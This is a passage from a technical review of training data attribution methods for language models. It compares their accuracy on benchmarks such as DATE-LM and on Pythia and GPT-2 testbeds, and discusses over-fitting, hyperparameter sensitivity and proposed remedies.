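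The speed advantage depends on having a small pool of candidate documents. Kreer and colleagues used 2,000 random draws, and each draw requires computing the loss of every candidate. Computing a loss takes about a third of the compute of training on the same text, so scoring all the text Pythia was trained on would take as much compute as roughly 670 pretraining runs. EK-FAC estimates the curvature once and then needs one gradient per document, so it takes less compute when the pool is large, as Kreer and colleagues acknowledge.

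None of this measures accuracy, and the one direct comparison of results on Pythia-2.8B was discouraging. Kreer and colleagues used an AI assistant's description of its objective as the query and found neither method's top three sequences readily interpretable. The Bayesian method's choices mostly shared common tokens with the query, such as "my" and full stops. Rerunning EK-FAC with the same settings sometimes gave different results.

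### Usefulness for a task

Jiao and colleagues built DATE-LM to test whether attribution scores help with practical jobs. It covers three, each with its own models and data.

To test how well each method chooses pretraining data, they took a model with 1 billion parameters at step 10,000 or 30,000 and trained it for 200 more steps on 100,000 examples from FineWeb, a public web corpus. Each method chose the examples that should most improve the model on LAMBADA, the word-prediction test. They then averaged the model's accuracy over seven other tests. For fine-tuning, they used Llama 3 8B and chose examples from Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers, to raise the model's score on a test of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) or varied reasoning (BBH).

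**Finding toxic examples.** This test mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples with 10,000 ordinary conversations. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if all the unsafe examples rank first and below 0.01 for a random ranking. A harder version adds safe refusals of toxic requests to the pool.

Fact tracing searches for the training documents behind a model's factual answers. In one test, names in the supporting documents were replaced with related ones, such as "Microsoft" with "Google", so that keyword search couldn't win on shared words alone. Recall@50 is the share of supporting documents that appear in the top 50 results.

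In the table, LESS is gradient similarity adapted to the Adam optimizer, and MATES trains a small model to approximate influence estimates. RDS+ is a weighted form of representation similarity, and WildGuard is a ready-made safety classifier.

| Task | Best attribution method | Best other method | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, step 10,000 | MATES, 47.8% | Educational-value classifier, 47.7% | 46.7% |
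| Pretraining data, step 30,000 | Gradient similarity, 50.3% | Educational-value classifier, 50.6% | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuning for MMLU | LESS, 60.0% | RDS+, 62.4% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning for GSM8K | LESS, 59.5% | BM25, 60.2% | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuning for BBH | Gradient similarity, 65.5% | RDS+, 66.9% | 65.6% |
| Toxic examples, Pythia-1B | LESS, 0.704 | WildGuard, 0.827 | – |
| Toxic examples among refusals, Pythia-1B | LESS, 0.515 | WildGuard, 0.817 | – |
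| Facts, Pythia-1B | LESS, 0.500 | Representation similarity, 0.376 | – |
| Facts, Llama 3.1 8B | Gradient similarity, 0.626 | Representation similarity, 0.625 | – |

No method was best in every setting, and simple baselines often matched or beat attribution. In fine-tuning, both gradient methods did slightly worse than random selection on all three tests, although they took about 11 times as much compute. Most of the differences are too small to rank the methods, since three random selections differed by up to 1.5 points.

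The small gains over random choice in pretraining are also slightly overstated. Jiao and colleagues mixed some randomness into each selection to keep the examples varied, tried up to four amounts, and reported the best result. Random choice had no such setting to tune, and attribution could do worse than random choice when the amount was badly chosen.

The attribution methods failed most clearly on the refusals. Adding refusals to the pool lowered EK-FAC's score with Pythia-1B from 0.571 to 0.313, while WildGuard's score hardly changed. A refusal trains the model to decline, so an accurate method should normally rank it as working against an unsafe answer. The attribution methods ranked many refusals among the most likely causes, apparently because they resemble unsafe examples in subject and style. The scores were still somewhat useful in the easier version, where retraining without the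 30 examples that LESS ranked highest made the model safer.

Attribution did best on facts, but Jiao and colleagues' claim that it consistently beat the baselines is too strong. With Llama 3.1 8B, gradient and representation similarity were nearly tied, and BM25 found more supporting documents than unscaled gradient similarity did (0.313 against 0.226).

Success at one of these tasks doesn't show that a method's scores are correct. The educational-value classifier was the best selector at step 30,000, although it doesn't use the model or estimate any document's influence. An accurate attribution method can also perform worse than WildGuard, because a classifier only has to recognise toxic text, whether or not the model learned anything from it.

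### Influence without a query

Attribution normally starts from a query, and the choice of query can determine the result. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoided choosing one by asking how far each training example moved the model towards its own final parameters. If θ<sub>t</sub> stands for the parameters before step t and θ* for the final ones, the contribution of the step's batch is

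‖θ* − θ<sub>t</sub>‖² − ‖θ* − θ<sub>t+1</sub>‖²

Consider a model with a single parameter that is now at 0 and will end at 10. A step to 3 cuts the squared distance to the final value from 100 to 49, so it contributes 51. A step to −1 raises the squared distance to 121, so it contributes −21. Nishida and colleagues divide a batch's contribution among its sequences according to each sequence's gradient.

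They applied this measure to 18 training runs, six of deduplicated Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 12 from PolyPythias. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, science and computing texts were common among the lowest contributors in the first half of training and became more common among the highest later. Literature showed the opposite pattern. The share of sequences that moved the model away from its final parameters rose from about 1% or less before step 70,000 to 8–10% near the end.

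The shift from literature to science was less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Among the lowest contributors, it appeared in the four models with at least 410 million parameters, while in the two smallest models science became more common towards the end. Among the highest contributors, there was no common direction across the six model sizes.

Nishida and colleagues checked part of the calculation by rerunning three stretches of Pythia-70M's training and saving every step. The rank correlation between scores computed from the public checkpoints and the exact scores was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. This is good evidence that, after the early phase, checkpoints a thousand steps apart are enough for this measure. The check doesn't test whether the measure predicts changes in the model's behaviour.

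They also replaced the final parameters with those from an earlier checkpoint. Using step 140,000 as the endpoint hardly changed the rankings (a correlation of 0.997), but the average correlation was 0.57 for step 120,000, −0.17 for step 70,000 and −0.55 for step 30,000. They conclude that the scores depend on the chosen endpoint. But much of this drop probably comes from averaging over five stretches of training, some of which came after the endpoint, when the model was already moving away from it. For step 30,000, four of the five came after it. If the rankings agreed perfectly before the endpoint and reversed completely after it, the averages would be 0.6, −0.2 and −0.6, close to what they found.

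Repeated runs mostly gave similar patterns, apart from one that had failed in training. Nishida and colleagues found high consistency among three runs that supposedly differed only in their initial parameters. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that these released models all have the same initial parameters and data order, and differ from the original Pythia-160M only through a leftover gradient in the optimizer's state. Their agreement was therefore almost guaranteed, and the runs that changed both the initial parameters and the data order are better evidence that the pattern is stable.

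For comparison, Nishida and colleagues computed TracIn-style scores, using the loss on held-out Pile text from four subject areas as the query. These scores depended heavily on the subject and didn't consistently show the shift from literature to science. The two results are compatible, because parameters can move far without changing the model's predictions much. The distance measure describes the course of training but can't identify the source of a particular answer.

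### Causes outside the candidate pool

To save compute, many of these studies score only a sample of the training data, and no method can find a document that isn't in the pool. Suppose m documents taught the model something and a random sample keeps a share s of the corpus. The chance that the sample contains none of them is

(1 − s)<sup>m</sup>

A random 1% sample of the corpus has a 90% chance of missing every real source if there are ten source documents, and a 37% chance if there are a hundred. The attribution method will still return a top ten, and you can't tell from the scores that the real sources are missing.

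Pythia was trained on about 146 million sequences, so Kreer and colleagues' pool of 400 contained about one in every 366,000. They name the small pool as one possible reason for the poor results on Pythia-2.8B. Nishida and colleagues could draw 1,000 sequences from each stretch of training without this problem because they were estimating what share of the text had some property, which a random sample can do well.

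To make up for missing sources, Sindlinger and colleagues combined a fixed sample of 5 million sentences with all the sentences they had identified as carrying each fact. This guarantees that the pool for each fact contains relevant sentences, but it also makes the test easier, because the pool includes only a fraction of the irrelevant sentences that would compete with them in the full corpus. The share of relevant sentences in the top ten is therefore probably higher than a full search would give.

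The size of the pool can drastically change how well a method scores. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK with 300 irrelevant sentences per query, as earlier studies had done, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. When they searched all 19.6 million sentences, it fell to 0.001. They attribute the drop mainly to the type of gradient TRAK uses and the lack of scaling, which did little harm in a small pool.

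A pool can also leave out a whole stage of training. LoRIF's search covered up to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples but none of the pretraining text. If OLMo 3 learned an answer in pretraining, the highest-ranked example may have taught it only how to phrase the answer.

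## Over-fitting to one corpus, and whether results carry over

Developers can fit an attribution method to the results of the tests described so far, even though the method never trains on those results. They choose its settings, such as the amount of damping, the length of the shortened gradients, the layers and checkpoint it uses, the loss it differentiates and the weight it gives each token. They also choose the queries. If they try several versions against the same retrained models and publish the one that scores best, its score partly reflects that search.

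The winning version may have won by chance, or it may suit that corpus and do badly on others. More retraining on the same corpus would show whether it won by chance, but checking whether it does badly on others requires testing it on a different corpus.

### Picking the best of twenty

Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a method, and every version has a true LDS of 0.20. Each measurement has a standard error of 0.017, which is what 50 queries give if scores vary between queries with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 results lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

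0.20 + 1.87 × 0.017 ≈ 0.232

The team would report an improvement of 0.032 that doesn't exist. The expected best result is 0.220 with five versions and 0.243 with a hundred, so even a short search produces much of the false improvement.

Real errors aren't independent, because teams usually test all versions on the same subsets and queries. Subsets that happen to suit one version tend to suit similar versions too. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the expected gain from picking the top-scoring version is √(1 − r) times what it would be with independent errors.

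| Correlation between errors | Expected best of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.222 |
| 0.9 | 0.210 |

Versions that differ only in damping probably belong near the bottom of this table. The shared part of the error still raises or lowers all 20 results together, so you can't exploit it by searching over versions.

A search over loosely related versions of a method could produce some published gaps by luck alone, such as EK-FAC's 0.023 lead over gradient similarity on Pythia-14M. MAGIC's lead in fine-tuning tests is far too large to arise this way. Luck also can't explain why the Bayesian influence functions of Kreer and colleagues came last on Pythia-14M, since theirs was the method with the wide search over settings, and a lucky search would have raised its score.

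### How much the settings matter

In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how LDS changes with a method's settings. They tested TRAK, TracIn, LoGRA and three versions of the influence function on handwritten digits, small photographs, and GPT-2 with WikiText-2. They changed one or two settings at a time and compared the scores with 50 retrained models.

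For one version of the influence function, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The best settings also differed between datasets. Computing scores from the model after its fifth pass over the data worked best for the digits but poorly for the photographs.

Settings also interact. TRAK's developers had noticed that keeping more numbers from each gradient could lower the LDS, even though longer gradients preserve more information. Wang and colleagues traced this to damping. TRAK did badly with 8,192 numbers per gradient and little damping, but with well-chosen damping the longer gradients gave better results than shorter ones. Comparing gradient lengths only at TRAK's default damping of zero would therefore have wrongly suggested that shorter gradients are better.

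This affects comparisons between methods, because benchmark studies mostly reuse the settings from the papers that introduced each method. A method can then score worse on a new corpus because its settings were chosen for an old one. A newly proposed method has an advantage if its developers tuned it on the benchmark and left the other methods at their default settings.

It also means that a published LDS can overstate what a user will get. A researcher with a testbed can retrain models to find the best damping, but someone with a new corpus and one expensive model can't. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a way to choose the damping λ without retraining. Let g be the query's gradient, and let F be the matrix that stands in for the Hessian, computed from the training documents' gradients. For k = 1, 2 and 3, define

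t<sub>k</sub> = gᵀ (F + λI)<sup>−k</sup> F g

and then

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃)

The damped inverse multiplies the part of the gradient along each direction by 1/(σ + λ), where σ is the curvature in that direction and λ is the damping. ξ is close to 1 when the multipliers are nearly equal across the directions that matter for the query, and close to 0 when a few flat directions get far larger multipliers than the rest. Heavier damping makes the multipliers more equal, so Wang and colleagues pick the λ at which ξ averages 0.5 over a set of queries.

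In six experiments, this rule did much better than no damping and often came close to the best value. The rule uses 0.5 because that worked in those same experiments, but 0.4 and 0.6 did about as well, so it isn't finely tuned to them. All six experiments used images or piano music, and it is unknown whether the rule works for language models.

Researchers also have to choose the text used to estimate the curvature. Kreer and colleagues couldn't run EK-FAC over the whole Pile, so they used a million documents that another researcher had picked as representative by cluster analysis. They report that changing the make-up of this sample changes EK-FAC's scores, but they give no measurements, so the size of the effect is unclear. It could matter most outside open testbeds. A researcher who studies a model with secret training data has to guess what a representative sample looks like, and may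 get worse scores than the same method gave on Pythia.

### The same retrained models in paper after paper

Retraining takes so much compute that researchers share the results. The developers of Kronfluence, a software package for EK-FAC, released lists of the examples in 100 random halves of WikiText-2, along with GPT-2's losses after fine-tuning on each half. In September 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* used these to test EOGP, a method that keeps only the sign of each number in a compressed gradient. Wang et al. used retrained models from the dattri library. Vary et al., Quirke et al. and Deng et al. also tested on GPT-2 and WikiText. Much of what the field knows about attribution accuracy on text therefore comes from one small model and one small collection of Wikipedia articles.

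When separate papers reuse the same subsets, they amount to one long search for a method that does well on them. If ten teams each try 20 versions on the same 100 subsets, and only the successful ones publish, the published methods have been selected from 200 versions. The usual error bars don't account for this selection. For example, the EOGP tests include intervals obtained by resampling the 100 subsets, which reflect how much the result depends on the draw of subsets but not how many versions anyone tried.

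Over-fitting is a reasonable fear, since researchers have shown that settings change scores a great deal, that the best settings differ between datasets, and that teams reuse the same retraining results. But nobody seems to have shown that this reuse has distorted the published ranking. It would be fairly easy to test this directly by drawing 100 new halves of WikiText-2, fine-tuning GPT-2 on each, and rescoring the published methods with their published settings. If all methods dropped by a similar amount, the old subsets were merely favourable. If the methods developed on the old subsets dropped more than those that predate them, over-fitting would be the likely cause.

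The EOGP tests also show how a result from one testbed can shape evaluations on others. Retraining the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, was too expensive, so the developers instead measured how closely each compression method reproduced EK-FAC's rankings. They justified this with GPT-2, where agreement with EK-FAC's top 20 had a rank correlation of 0.95 with LDS across 28 configurations.

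That correlation is weaker support than it looks, because most of the 28 configurations approximate the same formula with different amounts of storage. Keeping more of each gradient therefore both brings a method closer to EK-FAC and improves its LDS. The correlation isn't evidence that EK-FAC itself is accurate on OLMo 2, and a better method that disagreed with EK-FAC would appear to perform poorly. The developers did rule out one simple bias. On the 7-billion-parameter model, they gave two rival methods the same EK-FAC curvature estimate, and EOGP still reproduced the rankings better.

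### Why benchmarks disagree about BM25

BM25 beats influence functions on some fact-tracing benchmarks and trails them on others. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* lists the tests by Akyürek et al. and Chang et al. on one side and DATE-LM on the other. It points out that these benchmarks differ in corpus, queries and task at once, so the results can't show which difference matters.

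The design of the tests explains at least part of the conflict. Akyürek's and Chang's groups counted a passage as correct if it states the fact, and such a passage usually shares names with the query. DATE-LM replaced names in the supporting documents to remove that advantage. BM25's position therefore depends heavily on how many words the benchmark's queries share with its passages. Jiao and colleagues also conclude from DATE-LM that performance is sensitive to the design of each task.

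This kind of disagreement can mislead in the same way as over-fitting, although it isn't over-fitting, since nobody tuned BM25 to win. A developer who had only one of these benchmarks would conclude that gradients add either little or a lot to keyword search, depending on which benchmark it was.

### Results that carried over, and results that didn't

A few studies have run the same methods in several settings, and the direction of a result has usually been more consistent than its size. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, the formula for AdamW beat the one for plain gradient descent in all 12 combinations of model and learning rate, but its rank correlation with the measured effects ranged from 0.09 for a small image classifier to 0.84 for GPT-2. The improvement probably carries over because it corrects a known mathematical error that affects any model trained with AdamW, but these results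 would not have let anyone predict the accuracy on a new model.

In Kreer and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of attribution methods on photographs did not carry over to text. On photographs, their Bayesian method matched EK-FAC, and both consistently beat gradient similarity. With Pythia-14M on text, gradient similarity scored nearly twice as high as the Bayesian method. The Bayesian method was also stable across a wide range of settings on photographs but sensitive to them on text.

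*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* proposes two changes to gradient methods. The first, using log-odds gradients, carried over from invented facts to real ones. The second, scoring each document by its top ten tokens, changed the result on real facts by at most six points in either direction. Even among the invented facts, the best number of tokens was larger for routing rules than for functions. The argument for log-odds gradients is based on how confident predictions affect gradients, so it applies to any corpus. The best number of tokens depends on how spread out the evidence is within a document, which varies from corpus to corpus.

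The broadest comparison measures agreement between methods, not accuracy. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on five fine-tuning datasets and seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They grouped methods by how similar their results were and checked whether the groups stayed the same. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings, the average was between 0.71 and 0.80, depending on the measure of similarity. Gradient methods mostly resembled each other, and so did text-embedding methods, but rank correlations between the two kinds were negligible. On most measures, the dataset affected agreement more than the model did.

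Schoenegger and Roth read too much into their results when they conclude that methods can agree on individual comparisons while disagreeing on the whole ranking. For each query, they took 2,000 random pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document in each pair another method would rank higher. Gradient similarity predicted the influence function's pairwise rankings well, although the average rank correlation between the two methods was close to zero.

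But rank correlation already measures agreement over pairs. The prediction model fits a single weight for each query, and that weight can be negative, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would get a perfect result. The more likely explanation is that the two methods ranked documents in similar order for some queries, tasks or models and in roughly reverse order for others. Anyone substituting one method for the other would then need to know which case applied.

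Evidence about model size is mildly encouraging. The groupings were stable up to 8 billion parameters, and the tokens that Coalson and colleagues selected with a 160-million-parameter model also worked for larger ones, though only on the same text. Matlin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry on how consistent data influence is across scales. But they also cite studies in which rankings of datasets from small training runs failed to predict what worked in larger ones.

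Results are least likely to carry over between stages of training. Matlin and colleagues define the value of a data change as depending on the checkpoint, the rest of the mixture and the remaining training budget. Text that helped build an ability may add nothing once the model has it, and other text may become useful only then. They describe experiments in which filtered text was better at first, but unfiltered text overtook it once the model had trained on the small filtered pool several times. In the OLMo 2 insertion experiment, post-training preserved most of the average effect but little of the variation between individual pairs. A method that is accurate on a base model could therefore be useless for the assistant built from it.

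### What is peculiar to the Pile and Pythia

A testbed's peculiarities are a danger to comparisons of attribution methods when they could change the methods' ranking, but they do little harm if they raise or lower all the scores alike.

The Pile is mostly English, which probably favours keyword search methods such as BM25. If a model learned a fact from a French article and states it in English, the two texts share few words for BM25 to match, but their gradients may still align. Kreer and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8B's losses on "She" and the French "elle" tend to rise and fall together, so scores computed from a model can work across languages to some extent. BM25 would probably rank lower among attribution methods on a multilingual corpus.

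**Sources.** The Pile's mixture of code, court opinions, medical papers and web pages could reward crude methods. Imagine a method that recognises each document's source and gives every document the average effect of that source. If effects simply add up and retraining is free of noise, its correlation with the results of retraining on random subsets is

√(share of the variance in document effects that lies between sources)

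If only a fifth of the variance lies between sources, a method that distinguishes sources but not documents within them would still reach a correlation of 0.45, about twice EK-FAC's score on Pythia-14M. Kreer and colleagues avoided this problem by using only Wikipedia passages. For a test on the whole Pile, researchers could draw subsets that all contain the same share of each source, which requires no extra resources.

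Repetition can change how attribution methods rank. In the controlled tests with invented functions, standard TRAK found more of the right documents than EK-FAC when one document stated each fact, and far fewer when fifty did. The Pile repeats its preferred sources and contains many near-duplicates, so it may favour methods that cope well with repetition. Researchers could test this by comparing the standard and deduplicated Pythia models, although the deduplicated ones were trained on part of their text twice.

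The Pile's text is all from 2020 or earlier, but its age shouldn't matter directly because no attribution formula uses dates. However, newer corpora contain more text written by language models, including rewordings of other documents. Such text can repeat a fact many times in different words, which would make keyword search harder.

The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, but researchers have mostly run retraining tests on much smaller models. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the passages that stated a fact and the passages that made the model more likely to produce it overlapped more as models grew. Text search might therefore do relatively better on large models, at least for facts.

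Pythia consists of base models, while most people use assistants that have been through several stages of post-training. Schoenegger and Roth found that instruction data contains repeated templates and personas, and that BM25 often matched examples on these instead of on the task. Gradient and embedding methods more often grouped examples by the behaviour they teach, although they also grouped safety refusals with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff. Reinforcement learning poses a deeper problem because it trains the model on answers the model itself generated, which a search of the corpus won't find.

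Most of these arguments are predictions. Nobody seems to have ranked the same attribution methods on two pretraining corpora, so there is no direct evidence of how far rankings from the Pile carry over to other corpora.

### The case for a common corpus

The field would be worse off if every team used its own corpus, because a difference between two methods' LDS results could then come from the text, the model, the subsets or the methods themselves.

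Testing methods on shared subsets correlates their errors, which limits the gain from picking a winner and also makes comparisons more precise. If each method's result has a standard error of 0.017, the difference between two independent results has a standard error of 0.024. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, this falls to 0.008. Reaching the same precision with separate subsets and queries would take about ten times as many.

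Sharing also makes replication affordable. Because they could reuse existing models, Wang and colleagues needed only about 100 hours on four A100 graphics processors for their study of settings, excluding retraining. Few university groups could have paid for hundreds of new training runs at each setting.

People also already know some of the flaws in a much-used corpus. Researchers have measured how much the Pile's held-out documents overlap with its training text, and have identified which filters spoil the split and which Pythia runs failed. A new corpus will have flaws too, and it may take years to find them. It is therefore sensible to keep the common testbeds for development and comparison, but to require other evidence before believing that a result is general.

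### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is for developers to report how many versions they tried and give every competing method the same amount of tuning. This takes some computing time but no retraining. Readers could then estimate how much of a lead might be due to luck.

Fixing the analysis beforehand also takes little effort. Developers would write down the settings, queries and measure of success before they see any test result. They lose flexibility, because a setting that turns out to be plainly broken has to stay in the main result, but they can still report a corrected version if they label it as added afterwards.

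Someone has to keep sealed queries secret. Kronfluence's released losses cover a fixed set of queries that are already public. If a team releases the retrained models instead, a tester can measure the loss on a new query with one quick calculation per model. New queries don't protect against over-fitting to the subsets, so some subsets should stay sealed as well. Holding back half of 100 subsets would raise the part of the standard error that comes from subsets by about 40%.

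Tuning an attribution method on one corpus and testing it on another is the most informative check for over-fitting, but it requires a second set of retrained models. For GPT-2, that means another hundred or so fine-tuning runs, which many groups can manage. For pretraining, it is realistic only with very small models or short training runs. The two corpora should differ in ways that could affect attribution, since tuning on one set of Wikipedia articles and testing on another would show very little about whether results carry over.

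Repeating the experiment with other random seeds multiplies the compute needed by the number of seeds. It guards against results that come from luck in training, but it can't show whether a method works only on one corpus.

Varying one property at a time is the best way to learn why a ranking changes. The controlled tests with invented facts varied repetition, distractors and the number of facts in this way, and the main set of attribution runs alone took about 2,400 GPU-hours. The compute required rises quickly if researchers also test how properties interact, since four properties with three levels each already give 81 combinations.

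### A matched-cost test on new text

Matlin and colleagues proposed a stricter test in November 2026. They argue that attribution should identify a property that makes text useful, and that this property should then help choose training data from a corpus that the attribution method has never processed. Their example protocol has these steps:

1. Train a model with 410 million or 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens from a discovery corpus, and use attribution to find which documents helped with a chosen ability.
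2. Work out what the helpful documents have in common, and build a simple classifier that recognises it without using gradients.
3. Use the classifier to select 10 billion tokens from a separate 20-billion-token corpus, and train a new 1-billion-parameter model on them from scratch.
4. Train rival models on text from the same corpus chosen by cheaper means, such as a quality classifier, a small model's perplexity or similarity to the queries.
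5. Compare the models on tasks that played no part in the attribution, with at least three seeds for each.

Every approach gets the same total compute, so rival approaches can put the amount that attribution uses in the discovery phase toward extra training tokens or trying other mixtures. Attribution succeeds only if it beats the best rival by a statistically significant margin, lowers accuracy on unrelated tasks by no more than half a percentage point, and raises perplexity by no more than 1%. If it fails for two different abilities, Matlin and colleagues would count their position as refuted at that scale.

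The protocol addresses several problems by fixing the success criterion in advance, repeating runs with different seeds, and testing on new text and new tasks. It also puts attribution at a disadvantage, because selecting the best rival result favours the rivals. If four rival approaches were equally good, the best of their measured results would be about one standard error above their true level.

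As with DATE-LM's tasks, a win would show that attribution is useful, but not that its scores are correct. The example corpora are also similar, since both could come from DataComp-LM, with filtered web text for discovery and the unfiltered pool for the test. A property that carried over between them might still not hold for code, scientific papers or text in another language.
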